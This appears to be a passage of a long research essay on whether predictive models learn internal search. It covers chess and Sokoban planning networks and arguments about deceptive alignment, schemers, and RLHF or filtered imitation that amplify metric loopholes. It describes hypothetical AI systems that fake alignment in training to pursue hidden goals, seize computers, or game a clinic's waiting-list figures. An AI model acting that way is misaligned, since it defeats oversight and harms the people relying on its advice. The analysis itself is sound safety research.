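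The network had learned a habit that was sensible in ordinary games and applied it where it didn't fit. So even when researchers find look-ahead inside a network, they can't assume that it determines the output. If a text predictor learned to search but its output didn't always depend on the search, it could be less dangerous than its ability suggests. Tests could also miss that ability, which a different prompt or further training might bring out.

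### Strong chess without explicit search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained transformers to predict the judgments of Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates. Computing them on one computer would have taken about 8,864 days.

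A short program uses the network to rate each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never examines the opponent's replies. The table compares this program with others on 10,000 puzzles and in a tournament. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about three points out of four on average.

| Player | Search during play | Puzzles solved (%) | Tournament rating |
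|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss's transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 95.4 | 2299 |
| Leela's policy alone | No | 88.6 | 2292 |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 95.6 | 2470 |
| Leela | Yes | 99.6 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, as used for training | Yes | 99.8 | 2711 |

The transformer earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because people resign lost positions that a program would play on, and because programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

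The transformer can't have memorized its answers, because fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluations. But learned shortcuts can also work on new positions, so strong play doesn't show whether the network searches. Leela's policy plays at about the same strength and looks ahead on some puzzles, so Jenner and colleagues think this transformer may look ahead too.

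The effect of depth also leaves open whether the network looks ahead. Among small versions with the same total number of parameters, one with 4 layers solved 40.5% of a set of puzzles, one with 8 solved 79.5% and one with 16 solved 81.3%. A version with 32 layers did no better than the one with 16. Extra layers would help a network work through a line of play step by step, but they would also help it recognize more complicated patterns.

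The complete program ranks consequences one move deep, although people call this chess without search. It lists the possible moves, uses the network to predict the result of each, and chooses the best with a few lines of ordinary code.

The program also played badly in some winning positions because Stockfish's training labels gave any forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. The network therefore rated such moves alike, and the program sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them. Some of these games ended in draws or losses. To prevent this, the researchers had Stockfish choose the move whenever the network rated all its top five moves above 99%.

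### A planner trained by reward

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push into a corner can make the level impossible. Unlike the chess policies, the networks in the two studies below were rewarded directly for the effects of their actions. They learned by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. In one version, the network earns 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking one off, loses 0.1 for every step, and earns 10 for solving the level.

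*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, on a box-pushing puzzle. For each square, probes could predict whether the network would later step onto it and from which side, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, which gave it more time to compute.

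The researchers then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations to represent the long route. The player took the long route in 90 to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they changed. When they edited the route for a box instead, the box took the long route in 56 to 81% of levels. Random changes of similar size produced the long route at most about a third of the time.

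*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a similar network makes such plans. The network keeps several grids of numbers that line up with the board. In one grid, for example, a high number on a square means that the plan is to push a box right from that square.

**Extending a plan.** A push to the right moves a box one square to the right, so the network extends the route by copying the high number one square to the right. It builds routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. It adds turns near walls.

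The network discards part of a plan when a route runs into a wall. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, leaving room for a different route. When the researchers removed the negative numbers, the network ignored the wall.

When the network could push a box either down or right, the two plans suppressed each other until only one remained. Cutting the connections between them left the network unable to choose.

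The wall experiment comes close to the test that the couplet studies lacked. The researchers removed the network's internal signal that a route would fail, and the network went on planning to use that route. This is good evidence that a predicted effect on the game helps determine the network's choice.

The same team's conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, call the network a "mesa-optimizer model organism". In biology, a model organism is a simple species, such as the fruit fly, that researchers study to learn about others. The team wants methods for reliably telling whether a network is an optimizer and what its real goal is. This network is a good place to test them because it has only 1.28 million parameters and the team can check how it works.

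They define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion, and they say the network contains plans, a model of how the game responds, and "sort of a value function". The hedge is reasonable because directions compete by the strength of their activations, which is not an explicit score of how well each complete plan would turn out. The 2019 definition of an optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective, but here the aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into how the network starts and extends its routes.

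The network had also learned to walk in circles before touching a box. This gives it time to plan, and waiting at the start helped it solve more levels. Five extra steps lower the score by half a point, which is worthwhile if they raise the chance of the 10-point bonus by more than 5 percentage points.

The network's recurrent design probably made planning easier to learn, but Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence.

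### Mazes and swapped goals

Maze paths are a simpler imitation task than chess. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, described a project to train small transformers on them by next-token prediction. Each training text lists which cells of a maze connect, gives a start and an end, and then spells out the path one cell at a time. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one path, and after a wrong turn the model can't reach the end without going back. As in the path-star puzzle, the hard part is choosing a branch by what lies at its far end.

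The post lists ways to distinguish search from shortcuts, such as testing the models on larger mazes or on mazes with several routes of different lengths. A network that searches should do better on these than one that has memorized common shapes. The post gives no results. The team later reported finding structured representations of the maze inside such models, which a search would need. But a network can represent the maze and still use shortcuts to choose its turns, and Noci and colleagues' standard transformer failed on most of its mazes.

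Ivanitskiy and colleagues also hoped to change the goal inside a network. If a network has a general search, it should find a good way to reach a new goal when researchers replace the old one, whereas a fixed routine for reaching the old goal would break or carry on as before. In a maze, researchers could leave the prompt unchanged, replace the network's internal representation of the end cell with that of another cell, and check whether the network writes a correct path to the new cell.

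Nobody appears to have published a full test of this kind on the chess or Sokoban networks described here. Bush and colleagues changed the route but not the goal. Their network still formed plans on levels with extra boxes and targets, or with walls that appeared and disappeared. So its planning can handle targets in new places, but the goal was still to put boxes on them. Sandmann and colleagues changed how much weight Leela gave to safety, but it was still playing to win.

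A harder test would be to change what counts as success, for example by asking a network to keep boxes away from targets. In chess, researchers could try to make a network play the variant mentioned earlier, in which a player wins by losing all their pieces. They could change one line of Ruoss's program so that it chooses the move with the lowest predicted chance of winning. But Stockfish calculated those chances on the assumption that both sides would try to win from then on. To play the variant, the network would need to predict what happens if it keeps trying to lose pieces, and it never learned that.

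A successful swap would matter for safety. It would show that the network's ability to plan is separate from its goal and could therefore serve a bad one. It would also give developers a way to find and change the goal.

### What carries over to text

These experiments address one objection to the idea that imitation could produce planning. Leela's policy was trained only to match another system's choices, but it learned to take its own later moves into account when choosing the current one. It didn't need a reward for winning, because the search that supplied its examples already accounted for winning.

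The games also made looking ahead much easier to learn than it would be from text. Chess has compact rules, and the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied receives some of them as input, since each square's vector lists the squares a piece could reach from it. The Sokoban network's grids line up with the board, and a push always moves a box to a neighboring square. The effects of a plan to shorten a clinic's waiting list have no such layout, and they depend on how staff and patients respond.

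A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a search can estimate the result of any move before the game is over. Text usually describes what somebody did or recommended. Even when it includes the result, as in a case study, it rarely describes what the other options would have led to.

In a comparison by Ruoss and colleagues, a small transformer trained to copy Stockfish's best move in each position solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles, while one trained to predict Stockfish's estimate for every legal move solved 83.3%. Much of the difference probably comes from the second model having more training data, since a position has about 30 legal moves but only one best move. Training on human text is more like copying the best move, because the text records one choice per situation, but the people who made those choices planned far less carefully than Stockfish.

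Some text is closer to the games, such as records of chess matches, proofs that either work or don't, and computer programs published with their tests. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that learned from general text and was then tuned to follow instructions. Given the moves of a game as text, it solved 66.5% of the large puzzle set, more than AlphaZero's policy without search (56.1%). So a model trained mostly on text can learn to play reasonable chess, though its score doesn't show whether it looks ahead.

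If next-token training produces look-ahead in a language model, it is most likely to do so for subjects like these, where the rules are strict and the text contains many good solutions. Consultants' reports are much less promising because they would show which plan each consultant recommended to a clinic, but seldom how the rejected plans would have affected its waiting list.

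## If a predictor did search over outcomes, what would it aim for?

A search inside a predictor can exploit loopholes in the world only if its score depends on what happens in the world. Next-token training most directly supports scoring by the accuracy of the present prediction, which doesn't depend on that. Two other goals could fit the training record equally well but extend beyond the present prediction. One is long-run accuracy, which could favor making the world easier to predict. The other is some unrelated goal that the model serves by predicting well for now. Several arguments suggest that next-token training alone is unlikely to produce either goal, but they depend on which goals are simple for a network to learn, and that is hard to test.

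### Goals that fit the training record

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, describes a candidate goal by what the model tracks, called its "camera", and by how the model turns its expectations about the camera into an output. An ordinary language model's camera is the whole process that turns events into training text, in which people write, websites publish, and a program collects and filters the pages.

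An agent that minimizes its loss on the present token keeps track of what is in the training set. No such set exists once the model is in use, so the agent has to answer as if it were still in training, where the true probabilities score best. At the clinic, it would give the uncounted list a probability of 0.02, as the predictor of human advice would. The length of the waiting list doesn't affect its score.

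An agent that maximizes long-run accuracy may accept a bad prediction now to make later ones easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model will have to predict the clinic's weekly progress note for a year. If the clinic runs extra sessions, the notes describe real events and the model loses 2 bits on each. If patients go onto the uncounted list, the notes repeat the same good news and the model loses only 0.5 bits on each. The difference over 52 weeks is 78 bits. Raising the probability of advising the uncounted list from 0.02 to 0.9 adds about 3 bits to the model's expected loss in predicting human advisers, but reduces its expected loss on the notes by nearly 70 bits.

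So this agent chooses the loophole, although its score doesn't include the length of the list. If the manager bans the uncounted list, the agent looks for other advice that leads to dull notes. It would recommend extra sessions only if those led to the dullest notes.

On a fixed record, a sacrifice like this gains the agent nothing, so training would correct an agent that made one. The agent could survive training only by recognizing that sacrifices bring no gain there and waiting until they do. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the goal of long-run accuracy may mostly be a special case of deception.

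*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) defines deceptive alignment as a model looking aligned in training because it is actively trying to look aligned, as a means to something else. Hubinger separates this from ordinary dishonesty, in which a model may, for example, reproduce a common programming mistake because that is what people write, even though it could write the correct code.

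Suppose the hidden goal is to control as many computer systems as possible. In training, the agent gives the same probabilities as the predictor of human advice. In use, it might recommend the uncounted list if a quick success would persuade the manager to give it more access. It might instead recommend extra sessions to keep the manager's trust, and its advice could be faultless for years.

Hubinger and colleagues think deception is the main way a model with an unrelated goal could do well at next-token prediction. If the model pursued the goal openly, it would predict less accurately and training would change it.

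None of these agents has a short waiting list as its own goal.

### Why prediction may be the easiest goal to instill

Hubinger and colleagues believe that predictive models pose the easiest inner alignment problem they know of. Inner alignment means getting a model's own goal to match the objective that developers trained it on.

They argue mainly by comparing how much information each goal adds to what the model already needs. Any capable predictor needs a detailed model of the world, whatever its goal. Once it has that, "predict the next token" takes little more to specify. "Satisfy human preferences" takes far more, because the network has to store either the preferences or a way of finding them in its model of the world.

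A deceptive model can store a simple long-term goal instead of the goal its developers train for, and work out what they want each time it runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simplest long-term goal takes 10 bits to store, human preferences take 200 and prediction takes 12. Deception then saves 190 bits when developers train for human preferences, but only 2 when they train for prediction.

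The same comparison matters if the order in which a model learns things strongly affects the result. The model might first learn a rough stand-in for the training goal. If it comes to understand its training before the stand-in becomes accurate, it can keep the stand-in and only act as training requires. A simple goal like prediction leaves less time for this.

Next-token training also scores each prediction immediately, so it doesn't directly reward a model for valuing something far in the future, as a deceptive model must. But a capable predictor of people should already be able to plan for the long term, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent might fairly easily redirect that ability toward a goal of the model's own.

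A deceptive model must also have situational awareness, which means it understands that it is a model in training and how its outputs affect that training. This helps little in predicting ordinary web pages, but it helps somewhat with text by other AI systems, machine learning papers, and the choices developers made when they collected the data. Jacob Pfau, commenting on the paper, expected the benefit to grow as developers clean their data more strictly. For instance, if they remove duplicate pages, a model can gain a little by treating a page it has already seen as unlikely to appear again. Hubinger replied that awareness matters in next-token training, but less than when a model acts directly in the world. The paper says that the period without awareness could be long but should not last forever.

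The argument from simplicity is the hardest of these to assess. It depends on gradient descent favoring goals with short descriptions, and on a network holding its goal in a form with a definite length. A commenter on *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue recorded at the end of 2023 and published about a year later, asked why "the data was scraped in exactly this way" should be simpler than "the training episodes were rated in exactly this way". The commenter also doubted that models would have such precise goals before they were far beyond human ability, but found the arguments from awareness and short-sightedness more plausible.

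### The camera problem

Hubinger and colleagues raise a version of this objection themselves. In situations unlike its training, a predictor's output depends on what its "camera" is, meaning the source of the data it predicts. It might predict "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", or what would come from whatever source most probably produced the text in front of it. These predictions agree on the training data but may differ when no person is collecting the data or when several sources could have produced the same text.

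The simplest arrangement is probably the general inductor, which has to consider even the possibility that somebody is simulating its input. It would normally give the clinic ordinary human advice. But if it concluded that its input probably came from a simulation run by a hostile AI, it would predict whatever that AI would show it next. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem anthropic capture.

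To avoid it, the model has to rule out simulated sources, which makes its goal longer to describe. A deceptive agent doesn't need this rule, because it can choose whichever interpretation of its camera gives it the most power. This makes deception more competitive than it appeared in the simple comparison of goals.

But a deceptive agent needs a camera of its own. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it needs a way to count paperclips in any state of the world. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the outcome to depend mostly on which camera is simpler, and suggest that developers keep their data collection as simple as possible. The suggestion is sensible, but collecting web text involves many filters and exceptions, and nobody has shown how to compare the complexity of that process with that of a paperclip counter inside a network.

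A deceptive predictor would also be hard to catch. Hubinger and colleagues want to use predictors to predict what people would write in imagined circumstances, such as a research group working undisturbed for years. Developers can't check such predictions against real events, so a deceptive model could more easily write what served its goals.

### Running a harmful program

To use its limited computation well, a capable predictor might search for a program that solves the problem at hand. If it found a harmful program and ran it internally, it could do harm even if it aimed only for accurate predictions.

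Suppose the clinic's records include past recommendations from scheduling software, and the model has to predict the next one. It might look for a procedure that reproduces the earlier recommendations, find one that ranks plans by predicted list length, and run it on the present case. If the real software also counted treated patients, the two procedures could agree on every past case but disagree on this one. The model would then recommend the uncounted list because of a procedure it had found within the forward pass, even though its own goal was to predict accurately.

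A system that cared about patients would have a reason to reject such a program, but a pure predictor would not, because its score depends only on the prediction. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training models to audit their own searches, and having them do hard work in written steps so that no single forward pass is powerful enough to search over programs. Either approach requires the ability to check such searches before models can run them unseen.

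The in-context optimizers described earlier are the closest thing researchers have found to a predictor that searches over planning programs, but fitting a sequence is still far from that kind of search. A planning program would also have to control the predictor's output after computing a plan, and the chess network often discarded winning moves it had already found. The danger therefore applies to much stronger predictors than those in the experiments.

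Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a model that manages its own computation might treat the rest of the world as one more resource for making its current prediction. Even a goal that lasts for a single token could then lead the model to act on the world, for example by taking over other computers. They think this mistake would be hard to detect with behavioral tests without misleading the model about its situation.

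### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitators would very probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. Taking control and letting people die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of humans, so training discourages it. They conclude that anyone who expects such an outcome needs a careful argument.

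The reasoning is strong for situations like those in the training data. In new situations, it depends on the imitation staying accurate, which a good training score can't guarantee. The reasoning also concerns extinction, a much narrower question than whether the model would exploit loopholes. People do hide patients on uncounted lists, so a perfect imitator of people would sometimes recommend doing so.

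Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that an imitator could be catastrophic, restating each in their own words. Most of the arguments involve a subroutine that takes over the model to pursue its own goals.

One argument, from Yudkowsky, is that a predictor must decide what to think about to predict well, so it needs an internal part, a director, that steers its attention toward accurate predictions. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so he argues that the director would try to take control of the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the director's goal lasts only as long as one prediction. More importantly, the director needs a model of what its choices do. In the simplest such model, a choice affects the rest of the computation and nothing after that. This fits everything that has happened to the director, and modeling any further effects would not improve the predictions.

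Cohen and Hutter argue that the director's understanding of Earth, including the computer it runs on, covers only the choices the director actually makes. To compare options, the director would need additional machinery to model how other choices would change the world. A computation might in principle affect the outside world by making the hardware misbehave, but engineers build computers to prevent that, and the director would have no evidence of such effects before the first one occurred.

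This reply holds up well for a model selected only for next-token accuracy, and it gives a reason to expect such a model to respect the boundary between itself and the world. It is weaker for a model that can reason about its own hardware from the texts about computers in its training data, because such a model could infer an effect it had never observed.

In a later argument, Yudkowsky points out that a model able to simulate people reasoning about means and ends must contain that ability. He worries that such reasoning would lead to the conclusion that controlling people is the best means to almost any end. Cohen and Hutter reply that people reason well but a bit lazily, so imitating them doesn't require perfect planning. They also point out that a model can work out a plan without carrying it out. A subroutine could plan to manufacture computers by sending emails, but no email would be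 sent unless something connected the plan to the keyboard.

That is a good answer to fears about plans that stay inside the network, but not about plans the network writes down, since a reader or another program may act on them. At the clinic, the manager would carry out the plan. But a good imitator would write plans that a person might have written, so the harm would be of a kind people already cause.

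Krueger argues that a model might learn "shorten the list as far as possible" because it is a simpler idea than "shorten the list as a human adviser would", and then apply it without human limits. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to fit the entire dataset, and that the rule "act like a person, except in these few contexts, where you should act optimally" is more complicated than "act like a person". The clinic's records support their reply, because deletion gives the shortest list and almost nobody recommends it. The reply is weaker for a narrow kind of task in which all the recorded choices happen to be the best ones, because we couldn't tell from the data whether the model had learned to act well or to act like a person.

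Branwen suggests that a model might treat its own recent text as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continue it the way such stories usually go, though he claims only that this is plausible enough to discuss. Cohen and Hutter think this would happen only if somebody set up the story on purpose. Even then, the model would be imitating a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world.

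This works as long as the predicted author is human. But Hubinger and colleagues worry most about models predicting the output of other AI systems, possibly without anyone realizing it. If a model treated a text as the work of a very capable AI, predicting it accurately would mean producing the plan that AI would write rather than one a novelist would write. This becomes more likely as AI systems write more of the text on the web.

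### Schemers in the universal prior

Christiano's argument, which he considers possibly correct rather than likely, concerns an idealized predictor. It considers every computer program that could have generated its data and gives each a starting weight of

2^(−L)

where L is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight. This is the universal prior, and the ideal method of prediction based on it is called Solomonoff induction.

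Some of the programs in a universal prior describe whole universes, and some of those universes might contain intelligent beings. The beings could guess that someone elsewhere is using a universal prior to make important predictions. They could then broadcast data like that person's data, so that the program describing their universe predicts well, and later insert a false value when a wrong prediction would serve their interests. A predictor that gave this program enough weight would make that wrong prediction. Cohen and Hutter compare the beings to Descartes' demon, an imagined deceiver who controls everything a person perceives.

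The scheme works only if the beings choose our world from some range of important and exploitable worlds. Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler program could draw from that range directly, without any beings. The beings also have to find the exact place in our world that the data come from, which takes them as many bits as it takes an honest explanation.

If the version with beings is 20 bits longer than the direct one, its weight is about a millionth as large. Both versions predict the past data equally well, so no amount of data changes the ratio, and the mistake has a probability of about one in a million. If the version with beings were 20 bits shorter, the ratio would be reversed and the predictor would almost certainly make the mistake.

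Cohen and Hutter are right that the beings' version also needs bits to locate the data. Their claim that the direct version is shorter is less certain, because a short program can have complicated results. Specifying a universe with simple laws that produces schemers might take fewer bits than directly defining "important and exploitable". Cohen and Hutter argue that if the beings' version were simpler, we should also believe that a demon is deceiving us, which most people would take as a sign that something has gone wrong.

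This probably doesn't tell us much about real networks. Belrose and Pope (2024) note in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction and that neural networks look nothing like it. A general inductor of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe would face a similar problem if a network approximated one closely enough.

### Could a deceptive planner survive training on imitation?

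The last of the six arguments is deceptive alignment, adapted from the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers. In this scenario, a planner inside an imitator realizes that it is in training and that its outputs change its parameters. It imitates well so that training won't change it, then pursues its own goal once deployed.

Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper claims only that this might happen, and that its examples involve reinforcement learning, which they don't think tell us much about imitation. They also think training gives the planner no reason to form the necessary beliefs, because it could do everything training rewards while treating each computation as a complete world that ends with the prediction. This repeats their answer about the attention director and has the same weakness, because situational awareness slightly improves prediction.

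Their other reply is that gradient descent should replace a deceptive network's planner with a fixed "yes" or reuse its parameters for something more helpful. The network must still contain a component that predicts what a person would write. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve that component's output, which requires no planning. A planner that can only approve or reject the output also has too little influence to control how training changes its parameters.

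The two components might share parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare such a network to one that identifies both the subject of an image and the artist of an audio recording. If developers stop training the second network on audio, its ability to recognize artists fades as the shared parameters adapt to images.

This is a good reason to think that training would tend to remove a deceptive planner, though perhaps slowly. A component that makes no difference to the output receives little training signal, and a large network may have enough spare capacity to keep it for a long time. The network might also derive its predictions by planning, in which case removing the planner would make the predictions worse until something replaced it. Cohen and Hutter say that their argument isn't conclusive and depends on the network's design.

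### Are there more schemers than predictors?

Another argument for deceptive alignment starts from the number of possible goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X.

Belrose and Pope quote the version of the counting argument in a report by Joe Carlsmith, who calls deceptively aligned models schemers. In this version, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well for now helps it pursue that goal later. So there are more kinds of schemer, and other things being equal we should expect training to find one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the possibility deserves substantial weight because there are many ways to end up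 with a schemer, unless we know why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope respond with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The researchers used 992 problems for training, so the number of functions that get all of these right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

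Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. If training had picked one at random, the network would probably have learned a bad one, but it learned to add. Networks can represent the bad functions too. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and these networks often had parameters close to those of networks that worked well.

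Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments fail because gradient descent doesn't pick models at random. Treating all possibilities as equally likely also gives different answers depending on how you divide them. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a 50% chance.

One commenter replied that a correct counting argument is the same thing as a simplicity argument. If a goal has a short description, the remaining bits can take any value, so many different networks implement it. Counting this way predicts that networks will learn addition, because addition is simple. The question is then whether the simplest schemers get more weight than the simplest predictors.

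Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prediction goal takes 20 bits and each of 500 scheming goals takes 30. Each scheming goal has 1/1,024 of the prediction goal's weight, so together they have about half its weight. With 5,000 scheming goals, the total is nearly five times its weight. But if scheming also requires 15 more bits of machinery, such as situational awareness and the ability to keep up a deception, their combined weight falls to about 0.00015 of the prediction goal's. The number of scheming goals matters, but a few bits of complexity can easily matter more.

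The disagreement is about how much of that machinery the model has anyway. The commenter argued that when we discuss very powerful AI, we already assume it can plan and deceive. But deception takes extra computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story. The commenter accepted this as evidence against scheming, though possibly very weak. It could be stronger evidence for a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

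Another commenter pointed to an experiment in which an agent in a video game learned to run right instead of collecting a coin that was always on the right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. So a few varied examples can rule out many wrong goals, but not scheming, since a schemer would collect the coin wherever it was during training.

Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a goal in one place and a general planning engine in another. They think networks learn many habits triggered by context, which people then describe as goals. This fits several findings described earlier, such as the separate planning habits of language models and the Sokoban network whose aim seems to be part of how it extends its routes. Their view makes scheming less likely, but it doesn't settle whether a predictor would exploit loopholes.

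In their example, a hospital system has a language model propose many plans for an operation, then picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that with more plans to choose from, the system would find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than ones that involve blackmail. Such a system seeks loopholes, though it isn't a schemer. It ranks plans by a predicted effect that is a poor measure of what the hospital wants.

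### Stated probabilities

In the comments on the 2023 dialogue, Hubinger said he had thought it unlikely that next-token training, or light training after it, would produce a coherent deceptively aligned agent, and put the chance at about 1%. Another commenter challenged this with a higher figure that Hubinger had given two years before. He then agreed that 1% was probably too low and changed it to 5%. The figures people have given cover different questions:

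| Source | What the estimate covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, corrected comment | Deceptive alignment from next-token training or light training after it | About 5% |
| Hubinger, describing a talk he had given | The same question; "pretty much my current well-considered view" | 5–10% |
| Hubinger, two years earlier | Deceptive language models, if language modeling is the first path to transformative AI | About 30% |
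| Another commenter | Deceptive alignment during next-token training, if that training alone produced AI able to replace all human experts | Perhaps 5% |
| Belrose and Pope | Spontaneous scheming in future AI systems generally | Perhaps 0.1% or less |

Hubinger explained that his 30% also covered cases in which later training turned a predictor into something else, so it doesn't contradict his lower figures. The other commenter gave 5% assuming an extreme case, where a model does enough hidden reasoning to replace every scientist without further training. The lowest estimate covers the widest range of systems, so Belrose and Pope disagree with Hubinger more than it first appears.

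All of these are personal judgments. A critic in the same discussion argued that models trained only on prediction had still not shown a consistent goal across different contexts. Another participant replied that this was weak evidence against the people being criticized, because few of them had predicted that such models would, and they had been concerned about future systems trained with far more reinforcement learning.

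## Can later training or imitation of goal-trained systems add consequence-ranking?

Developers rarely release a predictor without training it further. Some of that training scores the model on text it wrote itself, which removes the main obstacle to learning consequence-ranking. Researchers disagree about whether current methods build a consequence-ranker inside the network or mostly bring out behavior it had already learned from prediction, and much of the evidence fits both views.

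Pretraining is next-token training on a large body of text, and post-training is whatever training follows it. Post-training usually combines several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates selected examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers and people rate some of them. Developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the ratings with an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

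In the earlier example of two-token notes, favoring B lowered the model's loss only if its own first token went into the note. In RLHF and RLVR, the model's own text determines its score, so training can reward it for what its output leads to.

### Selecting a writer or keeping the planner

A pretrained model can continue text by many kinds of writer, and a prompt narrows down which kind it predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, asks whether RLHF does the same thing by changing the model's parameters, an idea it calls the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the fine-tuned model still predicts text, but now the sort that earns a high reward. The clinic's model, for example, would recommend whatever it expects a helpful adviser to write.

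The alternative builds on the earlier argument that predicting planners may require machinery for planning. Reinforcement learning might at first only make the model predict a very helpful person. To do that, the network has to work out what this person wants, which plan would serve that aim, and where the person would be careless or run out of time. But the reward depends only on the answer, not on how well it matches what anyone would say. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that gradient descent could therefore remove everything except the core optimization process. The network would then use the machinery that had predicted other people's choices to make its own choices.

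In the clinic example, we could distinguish a conditioned predictor from a model that had kept only the planner by changing the description of the adviser. The predictor should recommend different plans for an adviser who cares about patients and one who cares only about the numbers, while the planner-only model would keep recommending whatever earned the reward.

RLHF also weakens the previous section's reassurance that prediction is a simple goal to store. A fine-tuned model has to store in its parameters the condition that a prompt would otherwise supply. If "the right sort of helpful adviser" takes a long description, a deceptive model with a short goal of its own may be simpler to store.

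Hubinger and colleagues consider the conditioning hypothesis plausible but uncertain. They think it is more likely to hold if a network's starting point strongly affects the result of training, because the network starts as a predictor. To help it hold, they suggest mixing ordinary pretraining into RLHF, so that the network still needs its full ability to predict.

Even a conditioned predictor could be unsafe, because different conditions can lead to outputs that earn the same reward. A reward for helpfulness might select the condition "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Rewarding a model for images that people find beautiful could make it predict a more beautiful world, or a person who wants the raters' approval.

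### Imitation with a filter

Outcomes can also influence training that looks like pure imitation. Suppose the clinic's developers sample many plans from the predictor of human advice, try them out, and keep those after which the list got shorter. They then train the model to imitate the plans they kept, and repeat the process. For illustration, say 2% of the sampled plans use the uncounted list. The developers keep 90% of these and 30% of the others, since extra sessions often fail to keep up with new referrals.

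Out of 10,000 plans, 200 use the uncounted list, and 180 of those pass. Of the other 9,800 plans, 2,940 pass. Plans that use the list are then 180 of the 3,120 in the next training set, or about 6%. Each round multiplies the odds that a plan uses the list by the ratio of the pass rates, 0.9/0.3 = 3.

| Rounds of retraining | Plans that use the uncounted list (%) | All plans that pass the check (%) |
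|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 31 |
| 1 | 6 | 33 |
| 2 | 16 | 39 |
| 3 | 36 | 51 |
| 4 | 62 | 67 |

Someone who looked only at the last column would think the model was getting better at its job. In every round, the developers use the ordinary next-token loss on a fixed set of texts, and the model does best by matching them. The outcome affects which texts are in the set, much as readers' deletions did in the two-token notes example. Hubinger and colleagues mention FeedME, a method of this type that OpenAI used, and regard fine-tuning on outputs selected for high reward as essentially the same as reinforcement learning.

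After four rounds, the network need not contain a consequence-ranker. It may just have learned that advisers usually recommend an uncounted list. The ranking happens in the loop of sampling, checking and retraining, which can find loopholes by itself. Suppose 0.1% of the original plans turn away new referrals, and these also pass 90% of the time. If the manager bans the uncounted list after four rounds, about 8% of the remaining plans turn away referrals. Four more rounds raise that to about 87%, without any search inside the model.

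A filter can only select plans that the model already produces. If the model never recommends deleting the records, no number of rounds will make deletion common. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because it can only reward behavior that has been sampled.

Developers can also get outcome selection without repeated rounds, by putting the outcomes into the text. A decision transformer is trained to predict the reward first and then the output that earned it, so a user can ask for an output with a high reward. If the clinic's records label each plan as passing or failing, asking for a passing plan raises the probability of the uncounted list from 2% to 6% in one step. If the records give the final length of the list, a user could ask for the plan that brought it down to 90. Of the four plans in the original example, only the uncounted list was forecast to do that, so an accurate predictor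 would recommend it. The user supplies the goal, and the predictor finds a plan that fits it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a careless user could ask for rewards far higher than any in the model's training data.

### How strongly the reward pulls

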